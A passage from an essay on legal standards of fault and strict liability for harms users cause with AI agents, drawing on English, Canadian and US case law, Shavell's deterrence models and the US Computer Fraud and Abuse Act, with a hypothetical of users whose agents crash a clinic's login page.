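The main reason for the decision, though, was freedom of speech. People who fear that a jury will misread a joke or an angry remark may say less than the law allows, and requiring recklessness gives them some room for error. It is doubtful that this concern fit a case about repeated, unwanted messages to one person, and Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the reasonable-person test already protected speakers well enough. The ruling would matter to someone who posts a menacing message that a chatbot wrote for them, but it would not help a user whose agent floods a login page.

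### How English courts apply them

Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented a farmhouse near Oxford, sublet the rooms and moved out, returning occasionally to collect rent and letters. Police found cannabis there, and magistrates convicted her of being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking it and fined her £25, although they accepted that she had known nothing about it. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Lord Reid explained that when Parliament does not say whether an offence requires a guilty mind, courts must presume that it did not mean to make criminals of people who were "in no way blameworthy".

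He gave practical reasons as well. The stigma of a conviction grows with the seriousness of the offence, and plainly unjust convictions weaken public confidence in the law. If the magistrates had been right, hundreds of thousands of people who let rooms or took in lodgers would risk conviction every day, because no amount of vigilance can stop a tenant from smoking cannabis in private. Hart's argument rests on the same point. The prosecution had argued that the law needed to be strict enough to catch careless landlords, and that courts could discharge any innocent people who were also caught. But the magistrates fined Sweet even though they knew she was unaware of the cannabis, which shows how weak that safeguard is.

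In *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000), a boy of 15 had repeatedly propositioned a girl of 13 on a bus. A court convicted him of inciting a child under 14 to an act of gross indecency, although he said he believed she was older. The House of Lords allowed his appeal. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases*, it was not "compellingly clear" that Parliament had wanted strict liability, so the prosecution had to prove that he had no honest belief that she was 14 or over.

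The belief did not have to be reasonable. Lord Nicholls reasoned that convicting people for honest but unreasonable mistakes would punish them for negligence, and that Parliament must say so if it wants to do that. Parliament later did something similar in the Sexual Offences Act 2003. For many offences against children, a mistaken belief about age must be reasonable to be a defence, and if the victim is under 13, a mistake about age is generally no defence.

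Parliament can displace the presumption for serious crimes too. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) describes the case of Sally Lane and John Letts, parents accused of sending money to their son in Syria. The statute covered anyone with "reasonable cause to suspect" that money might be used for terrorism, and the UK Supreme Court held that this plain wording overrode the presumption. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the parents actually suspected this, even though the maximum sentence was 14 years.

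In 2022, the same court went further and held that displaying an article in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion of support for a banned organisation is a strict liability offence (*Supreme Court dismisses protestors’ appeal over PKK flag conviction*, UK Human Rights Blog, 2022). The offence carries up to six months in prison. The presumption would therefore protect AI users mainly against carelessly drafted laws, and a determined legislature could override it.

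### Is negligence blameworthy enough?

David never thought about the clinic, so it is unclear what choice a court could blame him for. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that nobody deserves punishment for negligence, because a person who does not notice a risk sees no reason to act differently, and people cannot notice things at will.

Hart defended punishing some negligence. He asked whether the defendant failed to take precautions that any reasonable person would have taken, and then whether this defendant, given his mental and physical capacities, could have taken them. If the answer to both is yes, the defendant had a fair chance to obey and failed to use it. A surgeon who forgets to count the swabs cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't think of it.

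Hart has the stronger argument where the danger is grave and obvious. People can train their attention, and much of our blame is for not bothering to think. But Alexander and Ferzan are right that David did something less bad than Carol, who saw the risk and carried on, so a legislature that punishes both should punish him less. Lord Reid was prepared to accept gross negligence as the mental element for some crimes if the alternative was to require no mental element.

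Hart's first question is harder to answer for new tools, because it assumes that people roughly know what a reasonable person would do. Drivers have had a century to learn this about cars, while users of a coding agent released last month have had only weeks. A jury that knows what harm followed may also decide too easily that the danger was obvious.

### Two reckless users and one failed server

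Suppose a sixth user, Frank, ignores the same warning as Carol, and his agent floods another clinic's page in the same way, but that clinic's server happens to stay online. Carol and Frank made the same choice for the same reasons, but only Carol caused a loss. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. If people deserve punishment only for what they control, Carol and Frank deserve the same punishment.

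Most legal systems would treat them differently. The Model Penal Code makes a reckless killing manslaughter, a second-degree felony, while recklessly endangering someone who survives is only a misdemeanour. A legislature could remove the difference by punishing the risk a person takes regardless of the result, but the state would then have to prosecute many near misses or punish Carol lightly.

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis offered an unusual defence of punishing completed crimes more severely than failed attempts. He imagined a system in which everyone who tried to kill someone drew straws, with a chance of the heavier sentence equal to the risk they had imposed on their victim. This lottery would treat offenders equally, because all would face the same draw for the same conduct. Lewis suggested that the present practice is a disguised lottery of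 this kind, in which the victim's fate determines the sentence. He was not sure that the lottery was just, and chance is an odd basis for deciding the length of a prison sentence.

The answer is simpler if desert sets only an upper limit on punishment. As long as Carol's sentence does not exceed what her recklessness deserves, she suffers no injustice when the state shows Frank some leniency. She may still complain that the state has treated her worse than someone equally bad. That complaint seems too weak to make her sentence unjust, but it counts against very large differences. A graded standard that gives Carol ten years and Frank a warning would be hard to defend on grounds of desert. Strict liability makes the problem worse, because only luck would separate Emma from every other careful user whose agent stayed on target.

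### Small fines

The argument from desert is weaker for a regulatory offence with a small fine. In *Morissette*, Justice Jackson explained that courts had come to accept such offences because the penalties were low, conviction did little damage to reputation, and defendants could usually prevent the violation with reasonable care. He traced part of the American practice to New York, where Judge Cardozo upheld fines for landlords and employers without proof of guilty intent. Cardozo stressed in 1918 that the fines were moderate, and he expressly left open whether a state could imprison people on the same basis.

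However, a conviction can do serious harm even when the fine is small. Sweet paid only £25, but the drug conviction disgraced her. An AI offence with "fraud" or "hacking" in its name could ruin a programmer's career even if the fine were trivial. Hart's argument also still applies, though with less force, because the person may have had no way to avoid even a small fine. If a legislature intends no blame, it can use a civil penalty instead of a criminal one.

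Small strict-liability fines make most sense for specific duties that a careful person can nearly always perform, such as filing a report by a fixed date. A duty to cause no harm with an AI tool does not fit that description.

### A defence of due diligence

Canada has a middle way. The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, had arranged for a contractor to dispose of its refuse, and some of it polluted two watercourses. Prosecutors charged the city with causing or permitting the pollution. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Justice Dickson divided offences into three categories. For true crimes, prosecutors must prove a mental element. For "absolute liability" offences, the act alone is enough. Between them he placed offences of "strict liability", for which prosecutors prove the act and the defendant can escape by proving, on the balance of probabilities,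 that they took all reasonable care. (Outside Canada, "strict liability" usually means what Dickson called absolute liability.)

Public-welfare offences would normally belong in the middle category. Riverview Legal's *Strict Liability, Absolute Liability, Mens Rea* shows that the Court ordered a new trial because the city had offered no evidence of due diligence and the trial judge had not considered the defence. LawNow quotes Dickson's doubt that absolute liability makes anyone more careful, since a person who already takes every reasonable precaution has no others to add.

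Under such a rule, as under the presumption of fault that the European Parliament proposed for civil claims, Emma would escape liability only by proving that she had taken due care. The rule punishes negligence but reverses the burden of proof. It is therefore open to the usual objections to punishing negligence, and it also requires the court to convict when the evidence is evenly balanced, even though the defendant may well have been careful. Lord Reid recommended a similar reversal for some English offences and was surprised that Parliament had not used it more often. Canada's Supreme Court accepted it in 1991 even for misleading advertising, an offence that carried up to five years in prison.

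Reversing the burden of proof is easier to justify for a company that runs AI agents as a business and can keep records of its tests and supervision. A person who asks a chatbot for help at home has no reason to keep such records, so a due-diligence defence could be legally available to them but nearly impossible to prove.

### Prison, minor penalties and damages

The case against imprisoning people without fault is very strong. Prison takes away a person's freedom and condemns them publicly, so desert, fair opportunity and proportion all count against it. Canada made this a constitutional rule in 1985, when its Supreme Court held that a province could not combine absolute liability with imprisonment for driving while disqualified. English and American law have no such general rule, as the flag case and *Balint* show, but that does not answer the moral objection. An AI offence that carries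 prison should require at least recklessness, or gross negligence where the foreseeable harm is grave.

It is less clear whether minor penalties should require fault. A legislature can reasonably allow a company to be fined for missing a clear duty without proof of what its managers were thinking, and a due-diligence defence removes most of the remaining unfairness with few drawbacks. Legislatures have much less reason to fine ordinary users for harms they could not have prevented.

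Damages do not express blame as punishment does, so the argument from desert hardly applies to them. When an AI system causes harm and no person is criminally at fault, Abbott and Sarch prefer changing civil liability rather than punishing the system. Hart's argument still has some force against damages, because a debt of $200,000 could affect Emma's life far more than the £25 fine affected Sweet's. This is a reason to attach insurance or a cap to any strict duty to pay.

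## Which standard deters harm better?

Legislatures also use liability to prevent harm. Someone who expects to pay damages or go to prison may use an AI tool more carefully, or may use it less. Economists who have analyzed these incentives find that the stricter rule often doesn't prevent more harm. The case for strict liability is much stronger for damages than for punishment.

### Care and activity

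*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the standard economic comparison. It considers only how well each rule reduces accident losses, leaving out legal costs and the distribution of income. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) sets out a fuller version. The basic model assumes that people weigh their expected costs, courts judge care accurately and everyone can pay damages. In the best outcome for society, an activity's benefits exceed the combined cost of precautions and expected harm by as much as possible. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

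Suppose a user has a coding agent test a login page, with a 0.1% chance that the agent will disable someone else's system and cause $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100. If the user spends $20 worth of time restricting what the agent can reach, the probability falls to 0.02% and the expected harm to $20.

| | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0 | $20 |
| Expected harm | $100 | $20 |
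| Total cost to society | $100 | $40 |
| User's expected cost under strict liability | $100 | $40 |
| User's expected cost under negligence | $100 | $20 |

Both rules lead this user to take care, and strict liability does not make them any more careful than negligence does. Under strict liability, spending $20 on care saves the user $80 in expected damages. Under negligence, it saves the full $100, because a careful user owes nothing.

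Strict liability can deter harm better when courts cannot observe a precaution, as in Shavell's example of a hunter who had seen hikers earlier in the day. A court could recover an agent's access settings but never learn whether the user read its plan before approving it. A user liable only for negligence would then have little legal reason to read the plan, while a strictly liable user would benefit from anything that prevented an accident.

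Strict liability also makes the user pay for the $20 of expected harm that remains after they have taken care, while negligence does not. If the user values the test at $30, it is worth running under negligence, where it costs them $20, but not under strict liability, where it costs them $40. If nobody else benefits, stopping is the efficient choice because each test costs society $40, but negligence lets the user continue at a net loss to society of $10 per test.

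The result changes if other people gain from the activity. The user might be a volunteer who checks free software that thousands of companies rely on. If each test is worth another $15 to those companies, the total benefit is $45, and society loses $5 for each test that strict liability discourages. In this example, any benefit to others above $10 makes negligence the better rule.

Shavell accepts that neither rule alone produces the right amount of an activity that benefits others. He would keep strict liability and pay a subsidy equal to that benefit. With $15 from the government, the volunteer's cost would fall from $40 to $25, and the tests would continue. This works in theory, but an official would have to know how much each use of a general-purpose tool was worth to strangers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, raises much the same objection to subsidies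 for developers, and it seems at least as strong for millions of individual users.

For most everyday uses of a chatbot, the harm that remains after reasonable care is too small for the choice between graded fault and strict liability to change what people do. The choice matters more for autonomous agents with access to other people's systems, though these agents may also bring larger benefits to others.

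Negligence can restrain some activities too. In a 1951 case about a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue that releasing a dangerous AI model can itself be negligent, however careful the developer is. A court could reason similarly about a user who ran an unpredictable agent on the open internet. Courts are less likely to interfere with activities that people generally accept. Ramakrishnan says few judges would let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops. So negligence mostly fails to limit activities that are risky enough to matter but not risky enough for a court to call them unreasonable.

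### Users who cannot pay

The model's result changes when the harm exceeds what the user owns. A user with $22,000 loses everything whether the judgment is for $22,000 or $100,000, so the larger judgment is no worse for them. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof".

Under strict liability, this user's expected payment is $22 without care and $4.40 with it. Care saves $17.60 but costs $20, so the user does not take it. Under negligence, a careful user pays no damages, so care saves the full $22 and is worth taking. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proved the general result that people start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

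Strict liability also no longer discourages the activity. A user who values the test at $30 will still run it carelessly, because the user's expected cost is only $22. Society loses $70 on each test ($100 of expected harm minus the $30 benefit). Under negligence, the same user takes care, and society loses only $10.

However, this advantage covers a narrow range. With these numbers, negligence induces care when the user has more than $20,000, and strict liability when the user has more than $25,000, so the choice of rule changes behavior only between those figures. Neither rule works below $20,000, and many people have less than that for a court to take.

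The $22 figure also depends on a careless user paying for every accident. In principle, a negligent person owes damages only for harm that proper care would have prevented, which here is four accidents in five. If courts could identify the accidents that would have happened anyway, the careless user's expected payment would fall to $17.60, and negligence would deter harm no better than strict liability. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, note that courts often cannot tell which accidents care would have prevented, and award full damages anyway.

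They recommend that a careless person pay in proportion to the probability that carelessness caused the harm. In this example the share would be 80%, or $80,000. That is still more than the user's $22,000, so the user would lose all of it after any accident and would again save $22 by taking care. In the model, this rule holds up at least as well as the other negligence rules when some people cannot pay and courts sometimes set the standard of care too high. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that, under more realistic assumptions, negligence can produce less care than strict liability.

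Insurance is the obvious remedy, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. In this example, full cover for a careful user would cost about $20, and $15.60 of that would cover losses beyond the user's $22,000 in assets, which an uninsured user would never have to pay. If a legislature made insurance compulsory, the premium would reflect the harm that remains after care, as strict liability is supposed to do, but insured users would have less reason to be careful unless the insurer could check. Shavell points out that insurers can verify a safety device more easily than a person's behaviour. An insurer could require users to limit which systems an agent may contact, but it would struggle to know whether a user was watching the screen.

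Shavell (2005) considers requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets before they may take part in a risky activity. This would keep out people whom damages cannot deter, but also poor people who would gain a great deal and cause little harm. A rule like this for AI tools would limit them to people with savings. Another option is to use the threat of criminal punishment to deter people who cannot pay damages.

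### Why prison changes the comparison

If a user pays the clinic $100,000 in damages, the clinic gains what the user loses, so society loses only the legal fees. If a court sends the user to prison instead, the user loses freedom and earnings, the state pays for the imprisonment, and the clinic gets nothing.

Suppose a prison term is as bad for the user as losing $100,000, and costs the state another $50,000. For simplicity, suppose also that prosecutors always catch the person responsible. The threat of prison would make even a penniless user take $20 worth of care, because care cuts the expected cost of punishment from $100 to $20. This holds whether the crime is one of strict liability or requires fault.

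The two standards differ in how they treat careful users who cause harm anyway. Under a fault-based crime they go free, and a careful test costs society $40, as before. Under a strict crime they go to prison, which adds $30 to the expected cost of each careful test (a 0.02% chance of an accident times the $150,000 cost of imprisonment) and brings society's total to $70. A user who values the test at $50 will still run it, because the user's own expected cost is only $40. Society then loses $20 on each test, whereas under the fault-based crime it would gain $10.

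Strict punishment would deter some users whose activity was not worthwhile, such as the one who valued the test at $30, but strict damages would deter them too without imprisoning anyone. The deterrence argument for strict liability therefore mainly supports requiring compensation. For people who can't pay, fault-based criminal liability gives the same reason to take care as strict criminal liability, while punishing fewer people.

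Under a real fault-based offence, some people would still go to prison, because the threat of prosecution would not deter everyone and courts would make mistakes. The figures for prison are also invented. A small fine is much closer than prison to a simple transfer of money, so the deterrence case against strict offences is weaker when the only penalty is a modest fine.

### A reason to stop at the smaller harm

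So far this section has considered users who choose how much risk to take, but some offenders choose how much harm to do. The economist George Stigler argued in 1970 that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence, because an offender who already faces the maximum penalty risks no further punishment by doing something worse. If the punishment is the same for stealing $5 and $5,000, a thief has no legal reason to take only $5. Economists call the deterrent effect of the additional penalty "marginal deterrence".

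Someone who has used an AI agent to break into a clinic's system could copy one file or wipe the whole database. If both carry five years in prison, the intruder has no legal reason to stop after copying the file. If copying the file carries only one year, wiping the database would add four years to the sentence, which gives the intruder a reason to stop.

Grading may deter fewer people from breaking in at all, because the lower penalty is only a one-year sentence. A legislature could raise the higher penalty instead, but not indefinitely. The argument for grading also assumes that intruders know roughly the penalty for each offence, and many probably don't.

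Stigler's argument supports penalties that rise with harm, as damages already do under strict liability. But the user with $22,000 would pay the same damages for any harm above that amount. A flat criminal penalty for "any harmful use" would not rise with harm at all.

Deliberate harm is also harder to deter than carelessness, which is a separate reason to punish it more severely. Anna, who wanted the clinic's system to fail, would probably have tried to hide her identity. If she had one chance in ten of being caught, a $100,000 bill would have an expected cost of only $10,000. The penalty also had to outweigh what she gained from the damage. David, who never thought about the clinic, had no such motive and no reason to hide. He needed a reason to be careful, and an ordinary duty to pay damages might have been enough.

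### Mistakes and the chilling of lawful use

Shavell rejects "chilling" as a general objection to strict liability. Critics often raise it, meaning that people give up something lawful and worthwhile because they fear the consequences. But if a user stops because the test costs $40 and is worth $30, society is better off, and the rule has reduced activity as intended.

His reply is right within the model, but it depends on the user paying only for the harm and caring only about expected costs. A 0.02% chance of owing $100,000 has an expected cost of $20. Someone with a house to lose might give up a test worth $50 to avoid that chance, even though the test would leave society better off. Insurance would solve this problem if it were available at a fair price. But nobody can insure against prison, and a conviction can do a careful user far more harm than they caused.

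A negligence standard can also make people too cautious, because courts sometimes misjudge whether a user took enough care. Suppose a user who spends $20 on care still causes $20 of expected harm, and courts wrongly find one in three such users negligent. The user then expects to pay nearly $7 in damages, for a total of about $27. Elaborate, well-documented precautions would cost $25 and lower the expected harm only to $18, but they would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to one in twenty. That would bring the user's total down to about $26, so the user would choose the elaborate precautions, even though the extra $5 of care prevents only $2 of harm.

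Shavell uses a similar example to explain why doctors order unnecessary tests. Under strict liability for damages, nobody has to judge the user's care, so this waste disappears. That is an advantage for new AI tools, because users can't easily predict what a court will consider reasonable. But if courts set the negligence standard so high that complying cost more than $40, the user would do better to take the ordinary $20 of care and pay for any accident, just as under strict liability.

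Removing the fault requirement from a criminal offence leaves lawful users with at least as much to fear as before, because they can be convicted even when the jury knows they were careful.

Researchers have measured some overcaution in medicine. In 1996, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospital spending on elderly American heart patients fell by 5% to 9% after states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the treatment had apparently protected doctors more than patients. Malpractice law is based on negligence, so the risk of overcaution appears to apply to fault standards as well as strict ones.

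For security research, the evidence is weaker. A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in 2016 on a survey of people who look for flaws in software. Of the researchers who responded, 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey did not count the flaws that went unreported or compare strict liability with a fault standard. But these researchers' work mainly benefits others, so even a modest risk of liability could make them stop when society would prefer them to continue.

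### The chance of being caught

These calculations multiply a penalty by its probability, which suggests that a legislature could make up for poor detection with longer sentences. A 10% chance of one year in prison and a 1% chance of ten years both give an expected sentence of about five weeks. The two threats would deter offenders about equally if offenders behaved as the simple model assumes.

Research on crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on an earlier review by Nagin, makes the same point to American policymakers. According to the Institute, even very harsh punishment does little to deter people who think they are unlikely to be caught. In a 2017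 review, the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary likewise found considerable evidence that more police reduce crime, and far less evidence that harsher sentences do.

Nagin's conclusion concerns the certainty of apprehension, but removing the fault element mainly affects what happens after the police have found a suspect. This weakens the argument that strict offences deter harm by making punishment more certain. Prosecutors can win more cases if they do not have to prove a state of mind, but that would make apprehension more likely only indirectly, if investigators took on more cases because they expected to win them.

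Detection will also vary with the kind of AI tool. Ramakrishnan notes that developers can log how people use a model kept on their own servers, but victims may find it hard to show that an attacker used a particular model that anyone can download. If the findings on ordinary crime also apply to AI misuse, a small improvement in tracing attacks could prevent more harm than a large increase in the maximum sentence.

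It is uncertain whether these findings apply to AI misuse. The reviews appeared before chatbots were widely used, and they mostly concern people who commit crimes deliberately. They may be a fair guide to Anna, but they reveal little about David, who did not know he was taking a risk. They also don't show how likely AI users think they are to be caught, or how many would respond to a strict rule by giving up lawful uses. To answer those questions, researchers would need to compare similar users before and after a change in the law, and count both the harm they caused and the useful work they abandoned.

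## How does computer-crime law grade the same harm?

Congress already grades punishment for harm like the clinic's. Section 1030(a)(5) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, defines three offences of damaging computers, which differ mainly in the defendant's state of mind. None of them mentions AI, so a user who does the damage through an agent faces the same rules as one who types every command.

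### Three offences of damaging a computer

The maximum prison terms below come from the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A court can also impose a fine.

| Offence | What the defendant did | Fault about the damage | First offence, no listed harm | First offence, listed harm | After an earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program, code or command | Intent | 1 year | 10 years (20 for serious injury, life for death) | 20 years (life for death) |
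| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |

The statute lists six harms that raise the maximum: a loss of at least $5,000 within a year; actual or potential impairment of someone's medical care; physical injury; a threat to public health or safety; damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security; and damage to ten or more computers within a year.

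Under the Act, "damage" includes corrupting data or software and making a system or its contents less available, so an afternoon's outage counts even if every record survives. "Loss" includes the cost of investigation and repair, as well as revenue lost while the service was down. The clinic's $200,000 loss easily passes the threshold.

The statute requires no mental state for the six listed harms themselves, so a reckless user who expected a small repair bill still faces the higher maximum if the bill reaches $5,000. The higher maximums for serious injury and death apply only if the offender tried to cause the injury or death, or caused it knowingly or recklessly.

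### The five users under the Act

Anna is guilty of intentional damage and faces up to ten years in prison. This offence does not require access, so she is guilty even if her agent never got into the clinic's system. If Congress had required access, it would almost certainly have excused people who overwhelm a computer from outside.

Ben was practically certain that the system would fail but had a different aim. The Act does not define "intentionally". If a court decides that the word includes practical certainty, Ben faces the same ten years as Anna. If the court requires purpose, prosecutors would have to charge him with reckless damage, which carries up to five years and applies only if he intentionally gained access without authorisation.

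Carol's case depends on that requirement. She read the warning and carried on, so she was reckless, but her agent flooded a login page that anyone could visit. If the agent guessed a password and got in, she is probably guilty of reckless damage. If every attempt failed, she can argue that she never accessed the clinic's computer. A court could hold that any request the server answers counts as access, but it would have to explain why sending a request to a public page was unauthorised. If Carol wins that argument, she has committed none of the three offences, although she knowingly risked a loss of $200,000. Prosecutors could still charge her with attempting to obtain information from the computer if they could prove that she meant to get in.

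David can be guilty of the offence of damage and loss even though he never thought about the system failing. If he knew he had no permission and his agent got in, he faces up to a year in prison. But he is not guilty if he assumed, however unreasonably, that the clinic had agreed to the test. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor, noted in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003) that most unauthorised-access laws require the defendant to know about both the access and the lack of authorisation.

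Emma escapes liability for the same reason. She never intended her agent to access the clinic's computer. That would be true even if she had set the agent's limits carelessly, because carelessness about where an agent goes is not intentional access.

Under the Act, liability therefore depends first on trespass and only then on carelessness. An intruder who tries hard not to break anything, but breaks something anyway, can go to prison for a year. A user who causes far more damage by neglecting an agent, without meaning to enter anyone's system, commits no offence under section 1030(a)(5). This approach is sensible if the main wrong is going where one has no right to be, but it suits AI agents poorly because their typical accident may be to enter a system without their users intending it.

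The strict offence is also milder than it looks. A different part of the Act sets the same maximums as for damage and loss, one year or ten after an earlier conviction, for getting into a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. If an intruder has read any data on the system, accidental damage therefore does not raise his maximum sentence.

Victims can also sue under the Act for violations that involve one of the listed harms, except damage to ten or more computers. The clinic could recover its loss from Anna, and from David if he knowingly trespassed. It could not sue Emma under the Act because she did not violate it, so it would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

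### The student who crashed the internet

The leading case on accidental damage is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In autumn 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a "worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was. The worm could get into a computer through flaws in an email program and a program for looking up other users, through trusted links between computers, or by guessing passwords.

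Morris did not want the worm to do any harm. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each computer already had a copy, because he knew that many copies on one computer would eventually crash it. But a programmer could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it had a copy. To prevent this, Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

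Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. He had badly underestimated how often it would query the same computer, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

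The offence then covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages them or prevents their authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove that he intended the damage. The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the harm. When Congress rewrote it in 1986, it put "intentionally" only before the access. A Senate committee had explained that the change would protect people who "inadvertently" stumbled into someone else's files, a concern about access rather than damage.

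Some of the legislative history supported Morris. A House committee had called the crime "malicious damage", and the Senate report described people who intentionally destroy data. The judges found the change in wording more persuasive. They also rejected his argument that he had only exceeded his authorized access. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, but he used the mail program to break in, and the worm guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

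Five years later, another federal appeals court followed *Morris* in *United States v. Sablan*, where a dismissed bank employee had logged in to the bank's computer with her old password. The court reasoned that nobody could be convicted under the statute without wrongful intent, because the unauthorised access itself had to be intentional. This is consistent with the presumption later applied in *Elonis*, which protects people whose conduct would otherwise be innocent.

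Congress has since divided the 1986 offense by level of fault, so a jury trying Morris today would have to decide how much he foresaw. His precautions are good evidence that he knew of the danger, which would make him reckless and expose him to up to five years in prison. If the jury believed he honestly thought one copy in seven was safe, he would face at most one year. His case is the closest precedent for a user whose agent does more damage than expected, but it does not help convict Emma, because Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers.

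### What makes access unauthorised?

If a user's guilt depends on trespass, the definition of trespass matters. The Supreme Court addressed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* (2023) reproduces. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and reported it to the sheriff's office. The FBI then had Albo offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database, supposedly to check whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, knowing that his department banned personal use. A court sentenced him to 18 months for "exceeding authorized access".

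The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, but not by having a bad reason for looking at information they are allowed to see. She described this as a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot access a system or a given part of it. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that permission to use someone's property normally depends on the circumstances, as it does elsewhere in property law.

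Barrett warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace rules or a website's terms of service, for example by reading the news at work or using a false name on Facebook. Government lawyers replied that the requirement of intent would protect them. Barrett pointed out that it would not protect someone who deliberately checks sports scores on a work computer. Any offence aimed at AI misuse would have the same problem if it covered harmless conduct, because people do harmless things on purpose and requiring intent would not protect them.

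In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Kerr concludes that the Act is now "fundamentally a trespass statute" and that breaking terms of service is not a crime under it. On his reading, a user who tricks a chatbot into writing something its terms forbid has not committed computer trespass, unless the user also gets into files or accounts that are off limits to them. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract or policy can make access off limits under the Act, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can. Kerr favours a test based on authentication, and expects that lower courts will have to distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps".

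The offences of reckless damage and of damage and loss cover only access "without authorization", not access that exceeds authorization. A receptionist who is allowed to use the clinic's booking system and recklessly crashes it with an AI agent commits neither offence. If she crashes it on purpose, she can still be guilty of intentional damage. Congress has therefore exposed outsiders, but not insiders, to prison for careless damage.

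### Security researchers

Some people deliberately enter systems without permission to find and report flaws. Their motive is no defence under the Act, but it can keep them out of court. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, sets out a charging policy introduced in May 2022. Prosecutors should decline to prosecute if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid any harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

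Carol would struggle to meet this definition even if she had planned to report her findings, because she went ahead after a warning that her test could take the site offline. A researcher who limited an agent to a few slow requests and stopped at the first sign of trouble would have a much better claim to meeting it.

The policy also bars charges for access without authorisation unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove that knowledge by pointing to a technical barrier, even one that failed, or to a clear written warning. They cannot treat a breach of a public website's terms of service as a crime by itself. In its 2014 policy, the department said only that such a prosecution "may not be warranted".

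This protection is weaker than a defence written into the statute. The Department of Justice states that the policy gives defendants no enforceable right, and a later administration could withdraw it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that the policy does not affect civil claims or state computer-crime laws, so a company that dislikes a researcher's findings can still sue. CyberScoop has reported concern that legal uncertainty discourages people from testing AI systems, which are spreading faster than the rules for them.

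### Criticism of the American penalties

In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, the law professor Paul Ohm calls the Act the most important federal law against hacking and points out its breadth and "open-textured language". *Van Buren* narrowed the Act but did not change its penalties.

The $5,000 threshold is the most questionable part of these rules. An investigation can cost that much even when the damage is trivial, and the victim decides how thoroughly to investigate. Yet crossing the threshold multiplies the maximum sentence by ten for intentional damage and by five for reckless damage. A second conviction raises the maximum for reckless damage to 20 years even if none of the listed harms occurred.

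The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposes in *CFAA (18 U.S.C. 1030) Penalties After Reform* that a financial loss should bring the higher maximum penalties only if it exceeds $10,000 and the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain. For reckless damage, the number of computers affected would count only if it reached 100 and the offender sought such gain. Impaired medical treatment, physical injury or a threat to public safety would still be enough by itself.

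Raising the threshold makes sense, but the gain requirement has an odd result. Someone who wrecked a bakery's ordering system out of spite, at a cost of $200,000, would face at most a year in prison because they gained no money from it. By the usual scale of fault, this is among the worst cases, since the offender's purpose was to cause the harm. EFF would keep the one-year maximum for damage and loss. Its complaint is about long sentences and minor harms, and it seems to accept that an intentional trespasser can be held responsible for accidental damage.

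### The British Act

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* divides the same ground differently.

| Section | Offence | Mental element | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using a computer to try to reach programs or data without authorisation | Intent to gain or enable access, knowing it is unauthorised | 2 years |
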